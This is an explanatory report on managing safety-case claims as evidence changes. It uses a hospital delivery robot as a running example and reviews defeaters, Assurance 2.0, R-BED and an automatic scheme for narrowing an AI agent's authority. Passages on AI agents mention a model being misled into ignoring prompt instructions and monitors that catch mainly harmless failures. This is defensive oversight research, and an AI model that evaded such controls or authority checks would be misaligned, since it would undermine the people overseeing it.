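Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, propose a similar asymmetry for permissions to operate robots. Each permission covers one robot, one type of task and one site. If a robot fails to meet the conditions for keeping its permission, it loses a level of autonomy without a human decision, and the permission becomes "suspended". An injury that needs treatment leads to automatic revocation.

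Earning full status takes much longer. For a robot that works with conditional autonomy near people in an institution, Eide and Holt suggest at least 400 supervised hours at the site and no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, which allows one intervention in 400 hours. The robot must also score at least 98% for reliably following its fallback procedure and have no unresolved near misses or injuries. Eide and Holt call these figures unvalidated proposals, and their paper is a company preprint without peer review.

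The asymmetry has a drawback. Suppose someone suspends each of C1, C2 and C3 four times a year and each re-review takes three days. If the suspensions never overlap, at least one of the three claims lacks support for 36 days a year, or about a tenth of the time. Some of those suspensions will be based on mistakes, and a staff member who dislikes the robot could cause several.

Requiring a name and a reason for each doubt, and letting the reviewer dismiss weak ones quickly, is a better protection than letting only senior staff suspend claims. With that restriction, the hospital might never hear about the wet floor. Gohar and colleagues consider a written rationale especially important when someone dismisses a defeater, because later reviewers can then check the reasoning. *Assay* also limits how long two parties can argue. When a reviewer objects to a claim, the person who made it must respond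 before the reviewer can rule again. After three objections, the dispute goes automatically to a human with authority to decide.

A more serious risk is that people may stop reporting problems. *ARC-2* (2026), which builds on ARC, warns that operators who expect a suspension to be permanent have a reason to avoid detection instead of fixing the fault. It proposes defined steps for lifting a suspension. First, the robot plans its actions and a person confirms every consequential one. A supervised trial follows, and then an audit of what went wrong and whether the repair worked. A system whose permission has been revoked needs full recertification.

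The same could happen in the hospital. A nurse who reports a near miss and then carries medicines by hand for three months may not report the next one. Having a reviewer available within a day would reduce that risk without lowering the standard of evidence, but the hospital would have to pay for the reviewer's time.

### Do people record what a decision depends on?

To know when to suspend a claim, people need to know what it depends on. There is some evidence that organisations leave this out of their records, though it comes from online content moderation, which has little to do with robots. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires a platform that restricts content or an account to give the user a statement of reasons. Online platforms also submit these statements to a public database.

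In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) examined 25 of these statements, each from a different platform. Brandes put the database's 396 platforms in a random order and worked down the list, taking the first statement shown for 2 November 2026 and skipping platforms that had none. Brandes checked 54 platforms to find the 25 statements. Because of database errors, two of the statements date from later in November.

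A language model then graded each statement as full, partial or none on ten questions, including what must stay true for the decision to hold. A second language-model agent reviewed the grades, and Brandes checked them after a revision, but no independent human coded the statements.

Only one of the 25 statements included anything about what the decision depended on. It told a host that they could return to offering short-term stays by updating their registration information. Brandes also reports a stricter reading, under which even this was only a partial answer.

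The database form has no field for this information, so a platform would have had to add it voluntarily in free text. The result therefore reflects the form's design as well as the habits of the people who fill it in. The sample is also small, nearly all of it comes from one day, and the public entries may differ from the messages that users received. The sample cannot show how often safety engineers leave out the same information.

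Still, the hospital can learn something from it about designing its own register. The form for accepting a claim should have a field for what the claim depends on, such as the braking motor and the floor surface, and the reviewer should fill it in while those details are fresh in mind. Otherwise, when something changes, the hospital has to reconstruct the dependencies from old test logs. The form for suspending a claim should record which of those dependencies has changed and what evidence would restore the claim.

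A field alone does not guarantee an answer, so somebody has to read the entries. One platform entered "VIDE", the French word for "empty", in the required field for the facts behind its decision. In a separate test, Brandes found that the format check for an earlier record template of his accepted a record with all 19 answer fields blank.

### How do other schemes label claims?

R-BED and the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel are the closest published comparisons. The metamodel is a standard from the Object Management Group (OMG), a software standards consortium, for representing safety cases and similar arguments as data. A draft of version 2.3 has six labels for claims. The default, "asserted", means that somebody makes the claim and that a supporting argument should exist or follow.

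| Working state | R-BED | Structured Assurance Case Metamodel |
|---|---|---|
| Supported with qualifications | "Supported (bounded)" | No equivalent; "asserted" doesn't show whether the evidence is adequate |
| Unresolved | "Unresolved" | "needsSupport", for a claim that needs more evidence or argument |
| Suspended pending re-review | "Unresolved" if the evidence is invalid; "Supported (bounded)" until a deadline if it only needs a retest | No equivalent |
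| Withdrawn | "Refuted" if evidence shows a violation; no status for an abandoned claim | "defeated" if counter-evidence or a counter-argument defeats the claim; no label for an abandoned one |
| No equivalent | "Not applicable", with a written justification | "assumed", "axiomatic" and "asCited" |

The metamodel's labels describe a claim's role in an argument more than its history. "Assumed" marks a claim that the engineers deliberately make without evidence, "axiomatic" marks one they declare to be true by definition or as a starting point, and "asCited" marks one that relies on a claim elsewhere. "needsSupport" shows that work remains, but not whether the claim had support earlier.

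The label "assumed" covers untested assumptions, which have no state of their own among the four. For example, C1 might rest on the assumption that visitors don't deliberately jump in front of the robot, which the hospital may never test. Under the four-state scheme, the hospital would list this assumption among C1's dependencies, so a report of teenagers playing with the robot would be a reason to suspend C1.

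*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests another set of labels: "supported", "degraded" and "unassured". As in R-BED, the labels are separate from the decision on what an agent may do. The paper gives no complete method for assigning them, and a "degraded" label alone doesn't establish that the claim still meets its criterion. For example, a porter who read "degraded" beside C1 would not know whether the robot could still be relied on to stop.

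### First states for C1, C2 and C3

Suppose the hospital opens its register on 1 October, while the robot is still waiting for approval to deliver without an escort. The engineers have some test results from the spring and summer, and the hospital's safety officer, who works outside their team, has reviewed them.

C1, the claim that the robot stops before touching a person, starts as unresolved because the 200 clean trials were too few to meet its limit and the engineers used only a standing dummy. Another 99 clean crossings would meet the limit for people on foot. Wheelchairs need separate trials, and the hospital cannot leave them out of the claim because patients use them in both blocks.

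C2 is the claim that a remote operator can halt the robot within 5 seconds. It starts as supported with qualifications. The hospital decided beforehand to accept at most 1 late halt in 100. The engineers timed 320 halts at different hours and in different parts of blocks A and B, and none was late, which is enough to meet the limit. The safety officer accepted the claim until 31 March, but only for software 4.2, the present wireless network and a trained operator at the desk. If the hospital replaces its wireless equipment in December, C2 is suspended before 31 March.

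C3, the claim that the robot parks clear of fire doors when an alarm sounds, starts as suspended. The safety officer accepted it in May, after the engineers sounded the alarm with the robot at each of 40 positions on its routes and it parked clear every time. In September, builders moved a fire door in block B. The claim is not unresolved, because it had adequate support in May, and the hospital has no reason to withdraw it, because nobody has shown that the robot would block the door in its new position. The engineers can probably settle whether the claim still holds by repeating the tests at the positions near that door, provided the safety officer agrees that the move doesn't affect the other positions.

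## How does a doubt about one claim affect the claims that rest on it?

The decision to let the robot deliver without an escort depends on T, the claim that this is acceptably safe. T needs C1, C2 and C3 to be supported, but on 1 October the hospital's register lists only C2 as supported, so the hospital can't rely on T yet. T is unresolved because no reviewer has ever accepted it.

Other cases are harder, such as when a doubt arrives after a reviewer has accepted T, when a claim has a second line of evidence, or when one of the supports turns out to be false. The effect then depends partly on what the doubt attacks.

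### What can a defeater attack?

The idea of a defeater comes from the study of everyday reasoning, in which new information can overturn people's conclusions. Someone who knows that birds fly will assume that a particular bird flies until they learn it is a penguin. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-case templates for autonomous systems, borrow a distinction between two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt it without being a reason to believe the opposite. Undercutting doubts may concern the evidence itself or the step from the evidence to the claim.

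| What the defeater attacks | Example for C1 | What might answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | The robot ran into the dummy in a repeat test. | Proof that someone had switched off a sensor before that test |
| The evidence | Part of the test log seems to come from another robot. | Records that trace the log to the right robot |
| The step from evidence to claim | Every dummy in the trials was standing. | Trials with wheelchairs |

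All three suspend the hospital's right to rely on C1, but their consequences differ if the doubt proves correct. A genuine collision may show that C1 is false, whereas a log from the wrong robot means only that the hospital has less evidence than it thought.

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, say engineers can refute a defeater, confirm it and then change the argument or the system, or accept the flaw as a residual risk if it is minor enough. Until they do one of these, the defeater is open. Their method rates claims only as true, false or unsupported, so the right-hand column below translates the outcomes into the hospital's four states.

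| Outcome | Example for C1 | State of C1 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | The robot also stops in time on wet floors. | Supported with qualifications, once a reviewer agrees |
| Confirmed | The robot slides on wet floors. | Suspended or unresolved until the engineers repair the robot or rewrite C1; withdrawn if the finding shows that C1 is false |
| Accepted as a residual risk | A visitor might drop a large sheet over the sensor. | Supported, with the risk listed among the qualifications |
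| Open | Nobody has tested on wet floors. | Suspended if a reviewer had accepted C1, otherwise unresolved |

In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, even a doubt (a "defeater") as vague as "I think there is something wrong here" makes the claim it challenges unsupported until somebody looks into the doubt. Engineers can keep refuted defeaters on file as commentary, so the next person with the same doubt can find the answer.

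### Arguing by elimination

Engineers can also build a whole safety case out of defeaters, by listing the reasons why a system might be unsafe and refuting them one by one. This approach, called eliminative argumentation, goes back to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that people could establish a scientific theory by refuting every reason why it might be false. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein adapted it to safety cases, and engineers have since used it on real systems, including the one that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider.

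The result is only as good as the list. Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate this with a newly installed light. The electrician argues that the light is fine because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are fine. Somebody then objects that a light should also keep working for a reasonable time. The bulb is a long-lasting LED, which answers part of the objection, but nobody has ruled out an early failure of the switch or the wiring. The claim that the light is fine therefore loses its support, even though the light currently works.

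In Assurance 2.0, by contrast, engineers first argue that the system is safe and then attack their own argument with defeaters, because people who have spent months building a case tend to notice whatever confirms it. The finished case must be "indefeasible", meaning that no overlooked or unresolved doubt could change the verdict.

### Rules for passing states upward

A claim that needs all its supports can be no more secure than the weakest of them. The argument for T has the form "if C1, C2 and C3 hold, and together they cover the dangers that matter, then T holds". If any of these conditions is missing, the argument does not establish T. The coverage condition is also a support, so a doubt about it affects T just as a doubt about C1 does.

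T's label has to reflect T's own history as well as the labels of the claims it rests on, so the hospital should not simply copy the weakest of those labels to T. While C3 is suspended, T is unresolved if nobody has ever accepted it and suspended if somebody has.

A qualification on one claim also limits the claims that rest on it. The safety officer accepted C2 only for times when a trained operator is at the desk. T therefore can't cover a night shift with an empty desk, even if C1 and C3 hold at any hour. T also expires as soon as any of its supporting claims does.

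A doubt about C1 does not spread sideways to C2 or C3. It is less clear whether a doubt about T should ever spread down to the claims that support it. If T turned out to need quite different supports, C1, C2 and C3 could all still be true, but the hospital might have spent months proving things that don't matter. Bloomfield and colleagues leave downward spread to human judgement, since engineers cannot calculate which part of the argument to rewrite. The standard for Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing safety arguments, leaves both downward and upward spread to expert judgement.

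#### Claims with independent supports

A claim may survive the loss of one support if another is enough on its own. Suppose the hospital fits the robot with a radio link, so the operator can halt it over the wireless network or by radio. The engineers time 320 halts by each route, and none is late. If the hospital then replaces its wireless equipment in December, the radio trials can still support C2, with the added qualification that the operator must use the radio. The reviewer should agree to this fallback when accepting C2. Otherwise the change suspends C2 until somebody checks that the radio evidence is enough.

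Two links that meet C2's limit of 1 in 100 only in combination do not qualify. If each fails in 1 of 10 attempts, and the failures are independent, both fail in 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of attempts, which just meets the limit. If one link is lost, the failure rate rises to 1 in 10, which exceeds the limit.

Bloomfield and colleagues are stricter. For a system with two redundant parts, they want the argument to cover each part working alone and both working at once, because the parts might interfere with each other. When a safety case offers two arguments for the same claim, they also require both to succeed. Otherwise the engineers could develop only one, and a reviewer who distrusted it would have nothing else to consider. Under their rule, C2 would lose its support as soon as either argument failed. As a compromise, the hospital could require both arguments for the first acceptance and then let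 C2 rest on one of them until a fixed date.

The supports for a claim can also look independent when they are not. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar and colleagues describe a drone that detects other aircraft by combining radar, cameras and the position signals that aircraft broadcast. Its safety argument rested on the assumption that combining sensors would make detection more reliable. But when the sensors were badly calibrated, combining them amplified their shared errors.

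#### When a support turns out to be false

Withdrawing a supporting claim removes a reason to believe the claim above it but does not make that claim false. The statement "if C1, C2 and C3 hold, then T holds" does not imply that T fails when C3 fails. Logicians call the mistake of inferring this "denying the antecedent". For example, even if the robot might stop in the way of the new fire door, unescorted delivery could still be acceptably safe if the hospital showed that staff beside the door can push the robot clear in time. If T had been accepted, it would be suspended while the hospital looked for such an argument.

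Some supports are harder to replace. Few people would call the robot acceptably safe if it regularly ran into patients, for example. If the hospital wants the failure of C1 to count as proof against T, it should state and defend a separate claim that T is false if C1 is false. Bloomfield and colleagues provide an "exact defeater" for this purpose, which states the precise opposite of the claim it attacks, so the claim is false if the defeater is true. When they published these rules, their software did not yet handle reasoning about false claims.

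### Working through the missing wheelchair trials

Suppose the safety officer had overlooked the lack of wheelchair trials in October. The engineers ran another 99 clean crossings with the standing dummy, bringing the total to 299, and the safety officer accepted C1. C3 passed its new tests beside the moved fire door, and the safety officer accepted T as well. On 10 November, a physiotherapist reads the register and points out that none of the crossing trials included a wheelchair user.

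The physiotherapist has no evidence that the robot would hit a wheelchair, but questions whether the trials support the claim, because a standing dummy may not represent someone who sits lower and moves on wheels. C1 is suspended that day, which also suspends T. C2 and C3 keep their states.

The hospital might first try narrowing C1 to "the robot stops before touching a person on foot". The 299 trials support this version, so the safety officer can accept it. T stays suspended, though, because patients use wheelchairs in both blocks, and the three claims no longer cover the dangers that matter there. Narrowing C1 has moved the gap into the argument above it, so a hurried reviewer who saw three supported claims in the register might restore T by mistake.

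To restore T, the hospital has to narrow it too, perhaps to a service corridor in block A that patients do not use. It also needs a new claim, C4, that wheelchair users stay out of this corridor during deliveries. C4 starts as unresolved and needs its own evidence, such as a locked door and a record of who has opened it. Once the safety officer accepts C4, T can return to the supported state, but only for that corridor.

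If the hospital does not narrow C1, it has to test with wheelchairs. Suppose 1 crossing in 20 involves one. Write p_f for the robot's failure rate with people on foot and p_w for its failure rate with wheelchair users. Then

overall failure rate = 0.95 × p_f + 0.05 × p_w

The existing trials show with 95% confidence that p_f is below 0.01, but they give no information about p_w. If the robot never stopped for wheelchairs, the overall rate could be almost 0.06, six times the limit.

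The overall rate can also hide a danger to the smaller group. A robot that always stopped for people on foot but ran into 1 wheelchair user in 5 would have an overall failure rate of 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, exactly the limit. The hospital should therefore apply the limit to each group separately, and the engineers need 299 clean crossings with wheelchairs as well.

| Event | C1 | T |
|---|---|---|
| The physiotherapist raises the doubt. | Suspended | Suspended |
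| The hospital narrows C1 to people on foot. | Supported with qualifications | Suspended until the hospital narrows T and the safety officer accepts C4 |
| The hospital keeps C1 as worded and prepares wheelchair trials. | Suspended | Suspended |
| All 299 wheelchair crossings are clean, and the safety officer reviews both claims. | Supported with qualifications | Supported with qualifications |
| The robot repeatedly runs into the wheelchair's footrests. | Withdrawn | Suspended, then withdrawn if the hospital finds no other basis by the deadline |

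When C1 is downgraded, T is downgraded automatically, but T needs its own re-review before it can be restored. This is because something else that T depends on may have changed during the weeks of wheelchair trials, and restoring C1 would not reveal that change.

### How well do people find and record defeaters?

The hospital in this example was lucky that a physiotherapist read the register. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, collected defeaters from the literature of 2004 to 2024 to make the search more systematic. Many papers contained parts of a safety case but never mentioned defeaters. The researchers were left with six safety arguments from ten papers, including their own work on small drones. Two of the researchers coded the defeaters independently, compared their codes and settled on seven categories.

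| Category | Example for a small drone |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | The drone receives a signal on the ground, so it will receive one in the air. |
| Context | The wind is stronger than expected and drains the battery. |
| Validity of evidence | The tests that set the maximum wind speed left out turbulence. |
| Requirements | Nobody designed the diagnostics to check the communications system. |
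| Structure | The transmitter fails and there is no backup. |
| Adversarial | Someone jams the communications. |
| Uncertainty | Something nobody foresaw makes the drone misidentify an obstacle. |

The missing wheelchair trials closely resemble the missing turbulence. They could also count as a logical fallacy, since the engineers generalised from too narrow a sample. The researchers concede that their categories overlap. The list is more useful for prompting doubts than for counting defeaters by type. The evidence behind it is limited, and the researchers have applied it to one new safety case but not tested it with users. They also warn that people who work through a fixed list may stop thinking of doubts that are not on it.

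The same group's *Defeater Cards* also gives each defeater a status of open, mitigated or residual. Gohar and colleagues mark the drone's sensor problem as open because the proposed remedy is not available on every type of aircraft and the drone might still fail to detect other aircraft. They mark a timing problem in a DNA circuit as mitigated, but the remedy has worked only under controlled conditions, and the circuit is still sensitive to temperature. A safety officer who read only the word "mitigated" could miss those limits, so the claim's qualifications should include them.

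The group has published twelve more cards from seven systems in addition to the two detailed examples. The researchers found that several defeaters in the literature were too vague to be useful and amounted to "Unless it doesn't work". They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which engineers record many minor doubts and leave out the serious ones. A long list of refuted defeaters is therefore weak evidence of a thorough search.

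AI models can produce doubts quickly. Viger and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to generate defeaters for two industrial safety cases, with 75 for a car's adaptive cruise control and 97 for the protection system of the Large Hadron Collider. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2025) analysed these 172 defeaters, although it also gives the total as 171. Two reviewers scored the flaw each defeater described, the flaw's location in the argument and the reason given for it. They gave each part 0 if it was missing or unusable, 1 if generic, and 2 if specific and reasonable.

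The reviewers often disagreed. For the reasons in the cruise-control set, they gave the same score in 42 of 75 cases, or 56%. Given how often each reviewer used each score, they would have agreed in 57% of cases by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was therefore −0.02. The highest kappa for any part in either set was 0.44.

Despite these figures, both reviewers thought that most of the defeaters were good. One gave the top score to 55 of the 75 reasons and the other to 50, but they disagreed about which ones deserved it. The scores measure only how well GPT-4 expressed a doubt, not whether the doubt was correct or whether answering it made the car or the collider safer.

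Rohlinger and colleagues then trained software to predict the scores, mainly from defeaters the reviewers had agreed on, and tested it on the disputed ones. Their best-balanced model reached an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match with the reviewers' ratings. It scored only 0.43 to 0.69 against each reviewer separately. The model agreed with the reviewers better than they had agreed with each other, but this was easier to do because the test set consisted of cases they disagreed on. In the collider set, the model also gave the top score to 47 of 50 flaws, compared with 23 and 42 from the two reviewers, so a hospital that used it to filter out weak doubts would remove very few.

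### Does the search for defeaters repeat hazard analysis?

Safety engineers already use hazard analysis to look for things that can go wrong. Rohlinger and colleagues cite Graydon's (2025) criticism that people have started using "defeater" to mean hazards and failures instead of flaws in reasoning, and that a general search for defeaters may not replace safety analysis. Bloomfield and colleagues compare a defeater in an argument to a hazard in a system, and expect some defeaters to reveal hazards nobody had considered.

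The drone examples show that the criticism is partly right. A hazard analysis should find a missing backup transmitter or a jammed signal without a theory of defeaters. It is less likely to reveal that the wind tests left out turbulence, because the fault is in the evidence, not in the drone. In the hospital, engineers might have listed collisions with wheelchairs as a hazard from the first day and pointed to C1 as the protection against them, but they would have found the gap only by comparing the wording of C1 with the trials.

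The hospital can avoid most of the duplication by sending new hazards, such as the ramp where the robot might tip over, to the hazard analysis. The search for defeaters can then focus on whether the evidence supports each claim and whether the claims cover the hazards on the list.

### Can every defeater be resolved?

Assurance 2.0 allows no open defeaters in a finished safety case, which sounds impossible. The taxonomy by Gohar and colleagues includes doubts that more evidence cannot remove, such as those caused by random turbulence, and dangers that nobody has thought of yet. Bloomfield and colleagues themselves say that no one can declare a hazard analysis perfect.

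The two positions are closer than they look, because Assurance 2.0 lets engineers close a defeater by accepting it as a residual risk, provided they justify why the risk is tolerable given its likelihood and potential harm. The method therefore allows doubts to remain as long as engineers have made a decision on each known one. It is reasonable to require this of the hospital too, because the next shift can't tell whether C1 still holds if a defeater is open and no one has decided what to do about it. Unknown dangers remain even when the register is complete.

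The weakness of this solution is that accepting a doubt takes much less work than answering it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* has a useful test for a related problem, which is that a decision-maker may not understand every part of a safety case. For each part they don't understand, the decision-maker records whether the decision depends on it. If it does, they have to learn more, explain why they can trust someone else's understanding, or treat the gap as a reason not to decide. A safety officer could likewise ask whether the decision depends on a doubt before accepting it as a residual risk under C1.

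Accepted risks can also go unnoticed higher in the argument. Under the rules of Bloomfield and colleagues, an accepted residual risk, like a refuted doubt, has no effect on the claims above it. But ten accepted risks, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a collision at a crossing, could add up to 1 in 100, C1's entire limit. The hospital should therefore pass residual risks up to T along with the other qualifications, so that the safety officer has to judge them together.

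## What may the system still do in each state?

A porter can see from the register that C1 is unresolved, but not whether the robot may leave the pharmacy. The hospital also needs a list of limits on the robot for each state of each claim. Those limits should follow from the harm the claim was meant to rule out. C1 was meant to rule out the robot running into people, so while C1 is in doubt, something else has to prevent that.

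Running the robot less often means fewer people get hurt, but each person who steps in front of it faces the same risk as before. Suppose it fails to stop in 1 crossing in 100, and 100 people cross its path each day. The chance of at least one failure in a day is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If the hospital cuts trips so that only 10 people a day cross its path, the chance falls to just under 10%. While C1 is unresolved, the true failure rate could be much higher than 1 in 100.

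Srivastava splits the expected harm on each occasion into three factors:

expected harm = P(failure) × P(harm, if there is a failure) × average severity

Better obstacle detection lowers the first factor. A porter who can stop the robot lowers the second, and a lower speed mainly lowers the third, since halving the speed cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter. Making fewer trips changes none of the three factors, so the few people who still cross the robot's path face the full risk. Locking the corridor doesn't change the factors either, but it prevents all crossings.

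Srivastava gives a hypothetical example in which an AI agent fails in 4% of sessions, 80% of those failures cause harm, and the average severity of the harm is 60 units, so the expected harm is 1.92 units per session. The company then adds a separate check on its server. The agent still fails in 4% of sessions, but only 1% of those failures now cause harm. The average severity rises to 70 units because the harms that still get through are the larger ones, but the expected harm falls to 0.028 units per session.

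### Decisions and rules in R-BED

Srivastava's R-BED method allows five decisions about a system.

| Decision | What the system may do |
|---|---|
| Deploy | Run within its approved boundary |
| Restrict | Run only within stated limits on scope, exposure, duration and population |
| Escalate | Do no more than it already has permission to do, while a higher authority decides |
| Remediate | Gain no further permission until the team has fixed the fault and the system has passed an independent retest |
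| Stop | Nothing, because the organisation suspends or retires the system or the capability in question |

Eight rules connect these decisions to the evidence. The strictest apply to claims that R-BED calls high-consequence, meaning those that guard against severe or irreversible harm. The organisation classifies claims without counting the effect of any safety controls, so a good control cannot move a claim into a more lenient class.

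An organisation may not choose "Deploy" while a high-consequence claim is unresolved or any important claim is refuted. It may still choose "Restrict", but for a high-consequence claim it must name a tested control, outside the AI model, that keeps the harm from reaching people. An instruction in the model's prompt would not qualify, because whatever misleads the model might also lead it to ignore the instruction. For the same reason, if the hospital doubts software 4.2, it shouldn't rely on a speed limit inside that software.

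Every permission also needs a named authoriser, an expiry date, a list of events that would invalidate it and monitoring that can detect those events. If the possible harm is severe or irreversible, the authoriser can't be the person who evaluated the system or the person who runs the service. The organisation must also state an upper bound on the remaining risk or admit that it cannot estimate one.

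Srivastava's hypothetical refund agent shows how the rules combine. After the company added its authorisation service, the claim that the server blocks refunds above the limit was supported. But the company also had an absolute rule that no unauthorised refund may go through, and it had no evidence from real use for that claim. The rules therefore barred "Deploy", and the company chose a 30-day pilot with 5% of customer requests. The 5% limit restricted only the scale of the pilot. Two server controls, both tested by someone outside the team, blocked the ways the agent could cause harm.

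"Blocked" still allows for some failures, though, because the retest could not rule out a failure rate of up to 6%. Srivastava accepts this for a small pilot in which people still approve refunds, but says general release would need a far lower limit.

R-BED has no suspended state, so the conservative choice for the hospital is to apply the rules for unresolved claims to suspended ones too. Nobody has tested whether the rules lead to better decisions. Srivastava lists it as an open hypothesis that the rules would stop decisions experts consider unsupported while stopping few they consider sound.

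### Narrowing an AI agent's authority

People make the decisions in R-BED, and they may take too long for software that acts many times a minute. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (ACCA), a preprint by another independent researcher, describes how software could narrow an agent's permissions automatically, with a trading agent as the example.

1. The person or organisation that the agent acts for sets a ceiling, which is the most the agent may ever do. In the trading test, the ceiling was $30,000 per order.
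2. The software checks whether each piece of evidence is valid, meaning genuine and in date, and separately whether it applies to present conditions. A test from a calm market may be valid and still not apply during a crash.
3. Evidence that passes both checks can support claims. A written policy then turns the supported claims into the agent's current authority, which may be smaller than the ceiling but never larger.
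4. Whenever the current authority changes, a version number called the authority epoch goes up by one. The number stays the same if a change has no effect on what the agent may do.
5. Each approved action carries the version number that was current at its approval. A gateway compares the two numbers before the action takes effect and rejects the action if they differ. The agent can then apply for a new approval.

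The last step deals with actions waiting in a queue. Suppose the software approves an order under version 41, and new evidence then lowers the agent's trading limit, creating version 42. The version check makes the gateway reject the order, so nobody has to edit the policy or cancel the order by hand. Without that check, a program that handles the queue might still send the order because it carries an approval.

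In the main test, the market moved from the conditions covered by the agent's evaluation to unfamiliar ones, while the model, tools and credentials stayed the same. The evaluation evidence was still valid for the original conditions but didn't apply to the new ones, so it no longer supported the claim that the agent could trade safely on its own. Before the change, the agent could place live orders of up to $10,000 without approval. Afterwards, it could only propose simulated orders of up to $1,000, which a person had to approve.

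When the market returned to familiar conditions, the agent regained its authority under version 3. The software did not reuse version 1, so an order approved before the disruption would still fail the check.

Another test applied two policies to the same evidence. The cautious policy stopped the agent from trading live, while the more tolerant one let it keep trading live on its own, with a limit of $5,000 per order. Limiting order size can be reasonable when the harm is financial, because it caps the loss on each order. A tolerant policy would be much harder to justify for a robot that might knock over a patient.

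In other scenarios from ACCA's set of six, the software denied actions that nobody had permitted, reduced the agent's authority after the model was replaced, and rejected an outdated approval before the order reached the broker. It ignored a harmless change to a dashboard's colours.

However, the broker was simulated, and all the scenarios came from trading. The tests show that the prototype follows its own rules, but they do not show that those rules prevent harm. They also do not establish what happens if authority shrinks just after the gateway's check, while an outside broker is accepting the order. The test gave the outdated approval directly to the gateway, so the queue was only an illustration. The paper also describes how authority should change when an agent learns or starts behaving oddly, but the scenarios did not test this.

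The hospital could use the same version check when it sends out the robot. If someone suspends C1 at 9:00, a delivery approved at 8:55 would fail the check at 9:05, and the robot would stay in the pharmacy. A robot that left at 8:58 would already have passed the check, so it would need a safe way to end its trip.

### Limits for the hospital robot

The table gives possible limits for the robot. The speeds and times are invented. The porter holds a handle that supplies power to the motor only while someone squeezes it. Each row assumes the other two claims are supported. "Withdrawn" means evidence showed the claim to be false.

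| Claim and state | Top speed | Area | Escort | Time limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 supported | 1.0 m/s | Blocks A and B | None | 31 March 2027 | The stopping tests covered these conditions. |
| C1 unresolved or suspended | 0.3 m/s | Locked service corridor in A | Porter with the handle | 30 days if unresolved, 14 if suspended | The door keeps patients out, and the porter can stop the robot for staff. |
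| C1 withdrawn | No driving | Workshop | Not applicable | Until a new claim has support | The hospital knows that the robot hits people. |
| C2 supported | 1.0 m/s | Blocks A and B | None, but a trained operator at the desk | 31 March 2027 | The operator can halt the robot in time. |
| C2 unresolved, suspended or withdrawn | 1.0 m/s | Blocks A and B | Porter with the handle | 14 days if suspended, otherwise 30 | The porter replaces the remote operator. |
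| C3 supported | 1.0 m/s | Blocks A and B | None | Date on the record | The robot parks clear of fire doors. |
| C3 unresolved, suspended or withdrawn | 1.0 m/s | Routes without fire doors | None | 14 days if suspended, otherwise 30 | The robot can't block a door that isn't on its route. |

The same state leads to very different limits for different claims. When C1 is suspended, the robot has to move slowly along a locked corridor beside a porter. When C3 is suspended, it can travel at full speed without a porter, because its speed doesn't affect whether it blocks a fire door. Even if C3 is withdrawn, some routes can stay in service, but the hospital has to accept a narrower version of T for them, because the original T covers all of A and B.

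The limits for C1 also depend on the possible harm. A light robot with soft sides might be allowed near staff at 0.3 m/s without a locked door if tests had shown that it couldn't injure them at that speed. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar distinction for AI that arranges hospital referrals and discharges. High-risk clinical orders remain drafts until a clinician signs them. For low-risk paperwork, the system generally sends a faulty draft back for correction instead of blocking it.

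A porter alone is not enough while C1 is unresolved. Suppose that when the robot is about to hit someone, the porter notices in 95% of cases, lets go of the handle in time in 90% of those, and the motor stops quickly enough in 99% of those. The porter then prevents 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.99, or about 85%, of the collisions. If the robot fails to stop in 1 crossing in 100, about 1 crossing in 650 still ends in a collision. But if it never stops for wheelchairs, it would still hit about 15 of every 100 wheelchair users whose path it crosses, and the engineers have no trials that rule this out.

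Srivastava uses the same multiplication for monitoring AI systems. The result is correct only if the failures people catch are as dangerous as the ones they miss. If the porter mostly catches harmless failures, the escort prevents less harm than calculated.

When several claims are in doubt, the robot gets the strictest limit in each column, and somebody has to check that the limits work together. On 1 October, C1 is unresolved, C2 is supported and C3 is suspended. The robot may therefore run at 0.3 m/s in the locked corridor, with a porter beside it and an operator at the desk, but only if the corridor has no fire door. The robot would take almost seven minutes to travel a 120-metre corridor that a porter could walk in less than two, so it saves no time under these limits. The hospital might still run it to collect evidence, but otherwise has little reason to use it.

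### When should a suspension take effect?

A credible doubt suspends a claim immediately, but the resulting restriction can sometimes take effect later, after a grace period. During that period, the hospital still relies on a claim it no longer considers established, so it has to consider how much could go wrong before the restriction begins.

Suppose the supplier installs new software overnight and the engineers need three days to repeat the stopping tests. At 100 crossings a day, 300 people will cross the robot's path before the tests are finished. If the new software fails in 1 crossing in 20, the hospital should expect 15 failures. Ordinary deliveries don't justify that risk, so a suspension of C1 has to take effect at once.

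A short grace period for C2 is easier to defend if C2 simply reaches its end date while the safety officer is ill. Nobody has changed the wireless network, nothing suggests that the operator has become slower, and C1 still protects people in the corridor. The hospital could allow three more days under the old limits, as long as it agreed to this when it accepted C2 and, as with R-BED's retest deadlines, doesn't extend the robot's permission in the meantime. Agreeing in advance makes it harder for a manager to invent a grace period when the hospital is busy.

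The reason for the doubt matters as much as the possible harm. Srivastava suggests default responses to several kinds of warning:

- If a serious harm has happened, the organisation stops the system until it has reviewed the case.
- If a safety control fails its retest, a higher authority decides what to do, or the system stops if that control was the only protection.
- If near misses keep happening in the same way, the team fixes the cause and retests.
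- If reviewers receive more warnings than they can handle, they pass the problem to a higher authority.

The last response is easy to forget, but without it a hospital with a backlog of unread warnings about the robot could keep running it at full speed because nobody had yet suspended anything. Srivastava describes these responses as illustrative.

### Can stopping or human control be dangerous?

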